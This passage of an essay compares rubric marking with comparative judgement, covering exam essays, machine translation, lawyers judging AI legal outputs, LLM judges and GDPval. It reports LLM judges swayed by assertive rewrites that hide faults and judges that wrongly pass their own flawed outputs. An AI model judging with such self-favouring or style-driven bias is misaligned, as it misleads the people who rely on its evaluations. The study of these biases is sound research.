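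What the trainer teaches also matters. In *Effects of rater training* (1980), John Bernardin and Earl Pence warned raters about halo effects and excessive generosity. The ratings then showed less of both but became less accurate, presumably because the raters spread out their scores whether or not the performance deserved it. In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt reviewed training for people who assess employees and found that accuracy improved most when trainees scored sample performances, compared their scores with those of experts, and discussed the differences.

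Accuracy in such training usually means agreement with the experts' scores, so it can't show that the experts were right. The training also doesn't test written criteria by themselves, because trainees learn from examples what a good performance looks like. Bloxham and colleagues similarly recommend that university departments agree on sample essays at each standard, and that lecturers spend more time discussing marks and less writing criteria. To separate the effects of criteria and examples, the clinic could give one group of evaluators a more detailed rubric and another group the existing rubric with a dozen scored letters, then ask both to mark letters in which it had planted faults.

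## Rubrics against comparison in marking essays and translations

Scored examples can help markers use a marking scale, but they can also replace it. In comparative judgement, judges decide which of two pieces is better instead of giving marks. A harsh judge and a lenient one can make the same choices, so the method removes the differences in severity that training failed to remove among Weigle's essay markers. Exam boards have tested it against marking with a rubric, and machine translation researchers have similarly tested their own methods.

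### How comparative judgement works

The theory comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they place one on a scale. He also assumed that a thing's apparent quality varies a little from one occasion to the next. If two essays differ greatly in quality, the better one will look better almost every time, but if they are close, judges will often disagree. The share of judges who prefer one essay therefore indicates how far apart the two are. Thurstone based his scale on the normal distribution, while recent studies mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. On the Bradley–Terry scale, judges prefer the better essay 73% of the time when the gap is one unit and 88% of the time when it is two.

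From the 1990s, researchers used comparative judgement to check whether different exams were equally demanding. Alastair Pollitt then promoted it as a replacement for marking in the conference paper *Let's stop marking exams* (2004) and in *The method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012).

Judges don't need to see every pair. A set of 150 essays contains 11,175 pairs, but about 1,000 comparisons can be enough to score them, as long as a chain of comparisons links every essay to every other. The simplest scheme pairs essays at random, with each appearing about equally often. Some of these pairs provide little information, because an excellent essay is almost certain to beat a terrible one. If one essay's modelled probability of winning is $p$, the information in the comparison is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. Pollitt's adaptive version therefore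 pairs essays whose scores so far are similar.

Researchers usually report the method's reliability as scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences between essays:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{V_{\text{scores}} - V_{\text{error}}}{V_{\text{scores}}}$$

$V_{\text{error}}$ is the average squared standard error of the scores. Comparing an essay with 16 evenly matched others gives 16 × 0.25 = 4 units of information, so its squared standard error is 1/4, or 0.25. If the scores have a variance of 1.25, SSR is 0.80. With the same error and a variance of 2.5, it is 0.90. A batch that mixes very weak and very strong essays can therefore have a higher SSR than a batch of similar essays, even if the judges are no better.

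*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments. It found that random pairing needed about 12 comparisons per text to reach a reliability of 0.70 and 17 to reach 0.80, according to *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024).

Adaptive pairing can inflate SSR. If eight essays are identical, judges can only choose between them at random, and the first round produces four winners and four losers. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the two groups are never compared again. The model therefore estimates a difference in quality between them from the first round's chance results, and later rounds can't correct it. With random pairing, first-round losers would keep meeting first-round winners and win about half the time, so the estimated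 gap would shrink. Real software pairs less strictly than this, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) describes two groups of examiners who compared the same 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. Yet the scores from random pairing agreed better with the pupils' results in other English assessments, which would be very surprising if the adaptive scores were that much more reliable.

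### Comparisons with rubric marking

In most studies, comparative judgement is reliable and agrees fairly well with rubric scores, but the agreement varies a lot. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews several of these studies. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, found a reliability of about 0.89 on argumentative essays by American high-school students, and a correlation of about 0.66 with rubric scores. Sims and colleagues (2020) used 60 essays by learners of English. Reliability reached about 0.90 after about 11 comparisons per essay, for both novice judges and trained raters, and the correlation with rubric scores was above 0.90. Şahin (2021) had English instructors compare 35 pieces by learners about 20 times each, and found a reliability of only 0.72 and a correlation of 0.51.

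Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them, so a moderate correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the two methods reward different things. If rubric scores had a reliability of 0.60 and comparative scores 0.89, the correlation could not be expected to exceed √(0.60 × 0.89), or 0.73, even if both measured exactly the same quality. Steedle and Ferrara's correlation of 0.66 would then be close to the maximum. The very high agreement that Sims and colleagues found may be partly because the same judges produced both sets of scores.

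Comparison still seems open to halo effects, although some supporters claim it avoids them because the judge makes only one choice. A judge who likes neat handwriting can prefer the neater essay, and there are no separate scores that might reveal the bias. When researchers had judges think aloud, they found that the judges attended mostly to relevant features but that handwriting had some influence.

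*Rank ordering versus marking*, a 2017 study by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator Ofqual, used 60 answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners compared answers in pairs, guided by a diagram of the qualities of a good answer. They made 705 to 892 comparisons per question, or about 23 to 27 per answer, and the scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.87 or 0.88. When six to eight examiners marked answers to the same questions with the usual mark schemes, the average correlation between two markers was only 0.52 to 0.54.

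These figures make comparison look far more reliable, but they aren't comparable. SSR describes a score that combines more than 20 judgements, while the correlation describes how well one marker agrees with another. If two markers correlate $r$, the average of $k$ markers has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.53$ and $k = 6$, this is 0.87, so six ordinary marks per answer should be about as reliable as 23 to 27 comparisons.

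Holmes and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which each examiner ranked all 60 answers to a question by quality, using six or seven sample answers as fixed points. The examiners' rankings correlated 0.59 on average with that of the principal examiner, the senior examiner for the paper, compared with 0.57 for ordinary marking. This difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the examiners who ranked answers had never marked that exam, whereas the markers were experienced, so ranking might have done slightly better with equally experienced examiners. Ranking took about as long as marking. The full set of paired comparisons took much longer, but Holmes and colleagues think fewer comparisons would have predicted other results as well as marking did, in a similar time.

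### The number of judgements

Benton and Gallacher suspected that comparative judgement works well because it combines many judgements and adjusts them statistically, not because judges see two essays together. They could test this unusually well because 17 other examiners had each marked the same 150 essays separately with a mark scheme.

They took the list of random pairs that the judges had compared, and assigned a different marker to each judge. For each pair, they replaced the judge's choice with the essay to which the corresponding marker had given the higher mark, and broke ties at random. The model then scored the essays from these pseudo-comparisons, although none of the markers had compared anything. Benton and Gallacher checked every set of scores against the pupils' English coursework and their results in English literature:

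| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two markers, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive comparisons | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
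| Pseudo-comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 markers | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjustment allows for how harsh each marker is and how widely the marks spread. It removed all of the adaptive method's advantage over a single marker and nearly half of the random method's. Adding a second marker removed the rest of the random method's advantage. The pseudo-comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real comparisons did, so seeing two essays together made no visible difference once the number of judgements and the statistical method were the same.

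Turning marks into wins and losses also discards information, since a win by one mark counts the same as a win by ten. The plain average of the 17 markers predicted much better than the pseudo-comparisons, though it used a few more marks per essay.

The figures are rough. The seven minutes come from markers' own estimates of how long they took over two questions, and with about 125 pupils, differences of a few hundredths in the correlations could be chance. The design was also flawed in a way that should have favoured comparison, because the judges who compared essays had marked this exam before and the 17 markers hadn't. Comparison still took longer than triple marking would have and predicted only about as well as double marking.

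Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, looked at single decisions, so that the number of judgements didn't matter. For pairs of exam scripts that a judge had compared, he asked whether the judge's choice or the scripts' original marks better predicted which pupil did better on other papers in the same subject. The marks predicted better in 16 of 20 data sets. In one set of English exams, for example, the difference between the pupils' results on the other paper correlated 0.66 with the ranking from the marks and 0.57 with the judges' choices. Several of the 20 sets draw on the same scripts, so they aren't independent tests, and the overall result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

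Gill suggests that judges may choose less accurately than markers, or may reward different skills. The other papers had also been marked with mark schemes, which might give marks an advantage as a predictor. A later Cambridge study tested this possibility with English essays and found that comparative judgement scores predicted no better when the outcome was also measured by comparative judgement.

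If combining judgements matters most, exam boards should look for the cheapest judgement worth combining. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested three candidates on GCSE English essays, with a different set of 150 essays for each. Fifteen examiners compared pairs and ranked packs of ten. Ten of them also tried "levels-only" marking, in which the marker gives 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, then adds the two. The ordinary mark scheme also asks markers to choose a precise mark within each level, which they find slow and difficult. The last column below shows the correlation with each pupil's mark on a similar essay in another exam:

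| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
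| Paired comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A rubric with two criteria, applied quickly by three people, gave the best results for the time spent. It took about as long as one ordinary marking and predicted the other essay significantly better. Paired comparison needed almost twice as many hours to predict as well. Walland and Benton warn that the differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant and that their reliability figures aren't strictly comparable. The examiners also worked under less pressure than in a real exam season, which is where the time for ordinary marking came from. Even so, the results are some evidence against the view that comparative judgement succeeds because it frees judges from criteria.

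### What overall marks reward

Agreement between overall marks and rubric scores doesn't reveal which criteria the overall marks depend on. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* used 3,436 exam essays from second- and third-year students in a science department. Markers gave each essay an overall mark as usual, and also rated it on seven criteria, from "fail" to "excellent". The researchers then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the overall mark from the ratings. They measured how much each criterion improved the prediction and converted the results to percentages. Separately, three staff members had decided how much each criterion ought to count:

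| Criterion | Expected, year 2 | Found, year 2 | Expected, year 3 | Found, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical reflection | 25% | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| Development of argument | 25% | 19% | 30% | 16% |
| Explanation of concepts | 25% | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Use of literature | 20% | 27% | 15% | 27% |
| Citation in the text | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Sentences, paragraphs and scientific language | 0% | 9% | 0% | 9% |

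Staff expected critical reflection and argument together to count for half the mark in year 2 and more in year 3, but in the model they accounted for about a third in both years. The difference could change a degree class. If a third-year essay was excellent on these two criteria and satisfactory on everything else, which the department scored as 85 and 55, it would get 73 with the expected weights and about 64 with the weights from the model.

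These percentages don't exactly measure the weight markers gave each criterion, because several criteria correlated above 0.7 with one another and the model could use one in place of another. The general impression behind a marker's overall mark may also have influenced the ratings. The study shows that markers' overall marks didn't follow the department's stated priorities, but it doesn't show whether the marks or the priorities were right. The department later replaced overall marking with a formula, which the model's weightings helped persuade markers to accept.

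### Machine translation

Developers of translation systems care more about which system is better than about the score of one text. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks systems using human judgements. Until 2016 its raters ranked several translations of the same sentence. From 2017 its official method was direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100 and the organisers adjust for each rater's severity and spread, much as Benton and Gallacher did with marks. WMT tried both methods in 2016, and they produced very similar rankings of the systems. Both methods ask for a judgement of the whole translation, so this result tests the effect of comparing translations, and it fits the evidence from essays.

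The ranking changed much more when professional translators looked for errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated leading systems from WMT 2020 for English to German and Chinese to English, using a catalogue of translation faults called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater marks each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and decides how serious it is. In the study's formula, a major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation adds 25. A sentence with one major error and two ordinary minor errors gets 7 points, and lower scores are better.

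WMT's raters had scored some systems as highly as human translators. Under MQM, the human translations scored clearly higher in both language pairs, and the ranking of the systems changed. The written criteria weren't the only possible cause, because the raters had also changed, from crowd workers to professionals. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give each translation an overall rating from 0 to 6, without marking errors, and these ratings favoured the human translations too. So the raters' expertise probably explains a good part of the change. The systems are now far out of date, but the finding about raters still applies.

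MQM is slow and needs trained specialists. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative in which raters highlight errors, call each one major or minor without naming a category, and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. As in Kahneman's army interview, raters consider the details before giving an overall rating, but no formula determines that rating. In a test on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translation, they found the results as good as MQM's, at a lower cost and without MQM specialists. WMT adopted the method the same year.

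### Comparing or judging the whole

Benton and Gallacher's test held the number of judgements constant, but the judges compared whole essays while the markers scored essays one at a time with a scheme. An advantage from comparing essays could therefore have cancelled out a disadvantage from judging each one as a whole. Two other studies separate these effects better.

Bouwer and colleagues had students judge 183 texts by primary-school children, each as a whole, using either fixed samples or pairwise comparison. Two students scored every text by placing it on a scale beside five sample texts of known quality. Two groups of six, only one of which had trained in pairwise comparison, compared the children's texts in pairs, with each text appearing about 15 times per group. The reliability of the two raters' average score was 0.91, against 0.82 for the trained group and 0.79 for the other. The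 scores from the sample texts correlated 0.87 and 0.81 with those from the two groups. The two raters made 366 ratings in total, while each group made 1,353 comparisons. However, the result comes from only two raters, and their scores bunched near the middle of the scale. Experts also had to find suitable samples first, and a scale made for descriptions of a school would not work for another task.

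Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of judging translations in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Raters marked MQM errors in one translation at a time, marked them in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. Seeing translations side by side made raters more consistent. When two systems made the same error, raters were more likely to mark it in both. Choosing the better translation took less work than marking errors, yet all three methods ranked the systems in much the same order.

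The raters used the same error categories whether they judged translations alone or side by side, so the gain in consistency is evidence for comparing. Marking errors and choosing the better translation as a whole produced similar rankings, which gives no evidence that either approach is more accurate. The essay studies suggest why comparing helps only sometimes. In an earlier study that Gill cites, examiners judged relative quality better than absolute quality, but they had no mark scheme for the absolute judgements. People who judge work alone need something to keep their standards steady, and a mark scheme or a few sample texts can do this about as well as a second essay. A study that compares one person's rubric score with the pooled preferences of several people, whether the work is pupils' essays or AI outputs judged by lawyers, also has to account for the number of judgements before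 it attributes any advantage to comparing or to judging the whole.

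## Rubrics against comparison in judging AI outputs

JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues' collection of lawyers' judgements, contains almost as many pairwise choices (1,530) as rubric scores (1,539). Yang and colleagues report results for both single and pooled judgements, which avoids the uneven comparisons that complicated the research on essays. Choosing between two outputs clearly beat scoring them on a rubric, but a follow-up test suggests that much of the advantage came from the length of the outputs.

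### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

The tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. They included redrafting an indemnity clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for possible jurors. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria added points for things the answer should contain, and others took points off for faults such as invented facts.

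Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three levels of quality. The prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so two lawyers seldom saw the same text. The 51 practising lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and alternated between the two methods. On one task, they scored an output from each level with the rubric. On the next, they chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

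| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the intended better output | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Median minutes per judgement | 1.9 | 4.7 | – |

The gap between the methods is about six times as large in rank correlations (0.758) as in win rates (0.127). Part of this difference comes from scale, because a win rate runs from 0 to 1 with chance at 0.5, while a correlation runs from −1 to 1 with chance at 0. Doubling the win rates and subtracting 1 puts them on the same scale as the correlations. They become 0.34 and 0.08, with a gap of 0.25.

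Pooling accounts for most of the rest. Each task had an average of 17 choices per pair of levels. If every lawyer independently has a two-in-three chance of choosing the output intended to be better, a majority of 17 will choose it 92% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, a majority will choose it only about 64% of the time. A difference of 13 percentage points between individuals therefore becomes nearly 30 between majorities, close to what pooling produced in the study. Averaging rubric scores also reduces the lawyers' random errors, but Yang and colleagues point out that collecting more scores wouldn't fix a fault in the rubric itself.

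Ranking only three levels adds a little more to the difference between the rank correlation and the rescaled win rate. Unless levels tie, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A method that swaps two neighbouring levels still puts two of the three pairs in the right order, which gives a rescaled win rate of 0.33 but a rank correlation of 0.5.

The win rates are a better measure of how accurate a single lawyer's judgement is. In 100 pairs, a lawyer who compares the outputs would choose the intended one about 67 times, and a lawyer who uses the rubric would score it higher about 54 times, counting ties as half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 19 points, so comparison probably does have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the correlations suggest.

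### Why the rubrics barely separated the outputs

When Yang and colleagues compared excellent with intermediate outputs on individual criteria that add points, the excellent output got more points 14.1% of the time, fewer points 10.5% of the time and the same number 75.4% of the time. Total scores still varied widely, so the lawyers weren't giving everything full marks. But the differences in scores had little to do with the outputs' intended level.

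A likely reason is that many criteria test whether something is present. Two memos that mention a required clause both get the point, even if only one explains what the clause means for the client. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those matched completeness. A rubric that graded the depth of analysis might have done better. The study is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against written criteria in general.

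Penalties caused a different problem when OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. On average, it awarded 9.4 points to intermediate outputs, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones. But it also deducted more points from the better outputs (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 respectively), leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, it scored excellent outputs above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Each occurrence of a fault carried a deduction, so longer answers probably gave the model more to penalise. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

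### The length test

The prompts that produced better outputs also produced longer ones. Excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and the output intended to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Someone who knew no law could easily have outperformed the lawyers by always choosing the longer output. The lawyers chose the intended output only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly weren't judging by length alone. They also didn't choose it more reliably when the difference in length was greater.

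To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues reversed it. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The excellent output stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one, still at the lower level of quality, with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B ,$$

where $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the word counts of the excellent output and the original weaker one. If these were 2,000 and 1,000 words, the new version would have about 3,000, so it would be longer than the excellent output by as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

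Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ for everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L .$$

Subtracting the equations gives $L$ = (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so $Q$ is 7.0 points. On these figures, length accounts for 66% of the advantage, and an excellent output would beat a weaker one of the same length 57% of the time.

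The equations assume that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. They also assume that rewriting the weaker output changed nothing else that mattered to the lawyers. That is doubtful, because a model that has to write 2,000 extra words may add useful analysis, or it may add padding that makes the answer worse. Suppose the rewriting changed the excellent output's advantage in substance by $d$ points. The second equation then becomes $p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q + d - L$, and the same two win rates give different answers:

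| Effect of the rewriting | $d$ | $L$ | $Q$ | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker output gained useful content | −10 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 41% |
| Nothing changed except length | 0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 66% |
| The weaker output gained harmful padding | +10 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 90% |

Even without this complication, the small number of lawyers leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the share that isn't due to length runs from 6% to 57%. Setting the 57% win rate for outputs of equal length beside the rubrics' 54.2% doesn't show how much advantage comparison keeps once length is controlled for, because the lawyers didn't score the rewritten outputs with the rubrics. Rubrics, too, may favour length, since a longer answer has more chances to mention whatever a criterion asks for.

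### Is the extra sensitivity quality or bias?

A preference for longer legal work may be reasonable. A memo that covers exceptions and rival interpretations usually needs more words than one that ignores them, and a client may lose money over an exception the memo left out. In that case, part of $L$ reflects quality. The preference is bias if the lawyers took length as a sign of thoroughness without checking what the extra words contributed.

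The speed of the comparisons gives some reason to suspect bias. At 250 words a minute, reading one output of 600 words and another of 1,200 takes about seven minutes, but the median comparison took less than two. This estimate exaggerates the problem somewhat, because each output appeared in two pairs and a lawyer wouldn't have to read it carefully twice. Yang and colleagues say that comparison may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

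They also tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. Given one output that a lawyer had chosen and one that a lawyer had rejected, their formula scored the chosen one higher about 67% of the time. That doesn't show that the lawyers responded to the features themselves, since well-organised work tends to have more headings.

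Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience chose the intended better output only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This seems to count against the view that comparison succeeds by drawing on tacit expertise, but the senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance. Senior lawyers may also prefer a short answer that gets to the point. If so, the intended order was wrong by their standards, and some of their apparent errors were good judgement.

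A confident tone can mislead evaluators, as length can. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with language models that are now long out of date, but it focused mainly on the people who evaluated the outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, lowered it much less.

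In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. They thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Across all the outputs, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may deserve to sound confident, which could explain the correlation but not why people missed more errors in assertive writing.

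This is not an argument for replacing overall ratings with criteria, because the crowdworkers who missed the errors were already answering a written question about whether the response was factually incorrect. A criterion about facts helps only if the person applying it looks them up. The crowdworkers also showed a halo effect. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be entirely true.

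### LLM judges and distracting features

Separating style from quality is easier with LLM judges, because a researcher can change the style of a response and ask the same judge again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did this with four openly available models. The judges either chose the better of two responses or scored each response alone from 1 to 7. Neither method used a weighted rubric, so the experiment tests the effect of comparing responses but provides little evidence about dividing quality into parts.

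One experiment started with the response that a judge had liked less. Another model rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but was told not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again. On average across judges, the preference switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

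When a judge switches its verdict, the earlier one may have been wrong, and any rewording might have changed a close decision. Separate scores may also be stable because they are coarse. A judge that gives every response a 5 never changes its score, even when a response really improves. Tripathi and colleagues found that when two responses followed all of the same formatting instructions, judges scoring them separately gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Judges comparing the same responses declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed it.

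Another of their experiments shows that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. The judges evaluated one response that followed three formatting instructions and another that broke one, two or all three. Both methods usually identified the better response. When the worse response was rewritten to sound assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if the response broke only one or two instructions. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before, so it still detected the faults despite the change in tone. Formatting instructions are easy to check, though, so the result may not hold for qualities such as legal judgement.

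Developers could exploit this weakness. Public rankings of language models often rely on LLM judges that compare answers in pairs. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models in one such ranking and made their answers more assertive. The models rose sharply in the ranking when the judge compared answers, but much less when it scored them separately.

The results on the lawyers' tasks, however, seem to favour comparison. Yang and colleagues tested eight recent LLM judges, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the intended output in 89.0% of its comparisons, but in 46.5% of cases when it used the rubrics. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 59.9% and 42.7%.

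Comparing two outputs may make a judge more sensitive to every difference between them, relevant or not, which would explain both sets of results. Tripathi and colleagues added an attractive style to the worse response, so extra sensitivity to style led to mistakes. In the legal tasks, the intended better output was nearly always longer, so a judge sensitive to length would appear skilled. Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% might reflect a good understanding of law, but always choosing the longer output would have scored 99.3%. The length reversal that Yang and colleagues ran with lawyers would be a useful test for LLM judges too.

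### Judges that favour their own work

Self-preference is less of a concern in the legal study, because one model wrote both outputs in every pair. Rankings of competing models are more vulnerable, since the judge may be related to one of the competitors. Pombal and colleagues measured this bias in 12 models by looking at criteria that an output had actually failed and counting how often the judge wrongly passed it:

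$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of failures passed in the judge's own outputs}}{\text{share of failures passed in unrelated models' outputs}} .$$

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of other models' failed outputs has a ratio of 1.5. Dividing by the rate for other models accounts for judges that are lenient with every model.

Most of the judges had ratios clearly above 1 on programming problems. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake. GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so errors in its code could be harder to find. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs by how difficult they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell to zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the other three, so difficulty explains some of the bias but apparently not all of it.

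On the instructions that a program can check, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, though only two were clearly so statistically. Pombal and colleagues used these instructions to compare the formats, with the same criteria in each. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they scored each one alone. When judges saw one output at a time, checking each criterion separately was not clearly better than giving an overall rating. As with distracting styles, whether judges compared outputs mattered more than whether they checked criteria separately, at least for the open models tested in every format.

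Criteria that leave more room for interpretation can let self-preference affect a final score. On the medical conversations, where the reference was only a majority vote of models, GPT-5's scores gave its own answers a bonus of four to five points out of 100 relative to other models' answers. Some judges, including Meta's Llama models, showed no self-preference. The bias tended to be stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that describe a fault. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

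Using several judges reduces the bias. On the programming problems, a majority vote of five models from different companies lowered the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from about 20 to about 4. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A clinic that uses an LLM judge to choose between letters from competing models should at least avoid using a model that wrote any of the letters.

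### Why GDPval uses expert comparisons

OpenAI nevertheless chose comparison for GDPval, its test of AI on professional work, though with human experts as the main judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide presentation or a legal document. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's work against a human professional's without being told which was which.

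Patwardhan and colleagues chose this method because the tasks are too complex to grade easily by machine, and because experts care about structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. They also argue that a win rate has no fixed upper limit, since researchers can replace the human work with a stronger model's output if models come to beat the professionals nearly every time. A rubric stops being useful for ranking once every model meets all its criteria.

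The experts spent over an hour on each comparison on average, much longer than the lawyers did, so they had less need to rely on a quick impression. They still agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to make the same kind of comparison agreed with them nearly as often, 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. The researchers also couldn't hide the source of every output, because some models had recognisable habits of style and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

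Appearance mattered a good deal in the experts' comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons and was particularly good at formatting and layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and it lost mainly because of formatting errors. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including how each page looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts' attention to appearance was not necessarily bias, because text that runs off a slide is a real fault, and an employer would object if an employee sent such a slide to a client. But the results don't show whether the experts gave appearance the same weight as an employer would.

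The experts also wrote down why they preferred one piece of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these explanations into types of failure. Like Sadler's marker, the experts reached a verdict first and named criteria afterwards. The explanations help developers see what to fix, although an expert may not always know what swayed her.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about half the ratings, its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In another 29%, the work was rated bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, which included wrong diagnoses and advice that could cause physical harm. Each catastrophic failure had counted as one loss, the same as a report that merely lacked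 some helpful detail, whereas a criterion as simple as "contains no dangerous advice" would have distinguished the two.

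## How much of human preference can be put into words

The rubrics in JudgmentBench hardly separated excellent legal work from intermediate work, but better rubrics might have done so. To find out how much written criteria miss in general, researchers need to search widely for good criteria and compare them with a predictor that doesn't use criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for texts ranging from jokes to mathematical proofs. Criteria captured much of what was predictable in people's choices, but usually less than a model trained directly on those choices. The size of the difference depends heavily on how it is calculated.

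### Three predictors of the same choices

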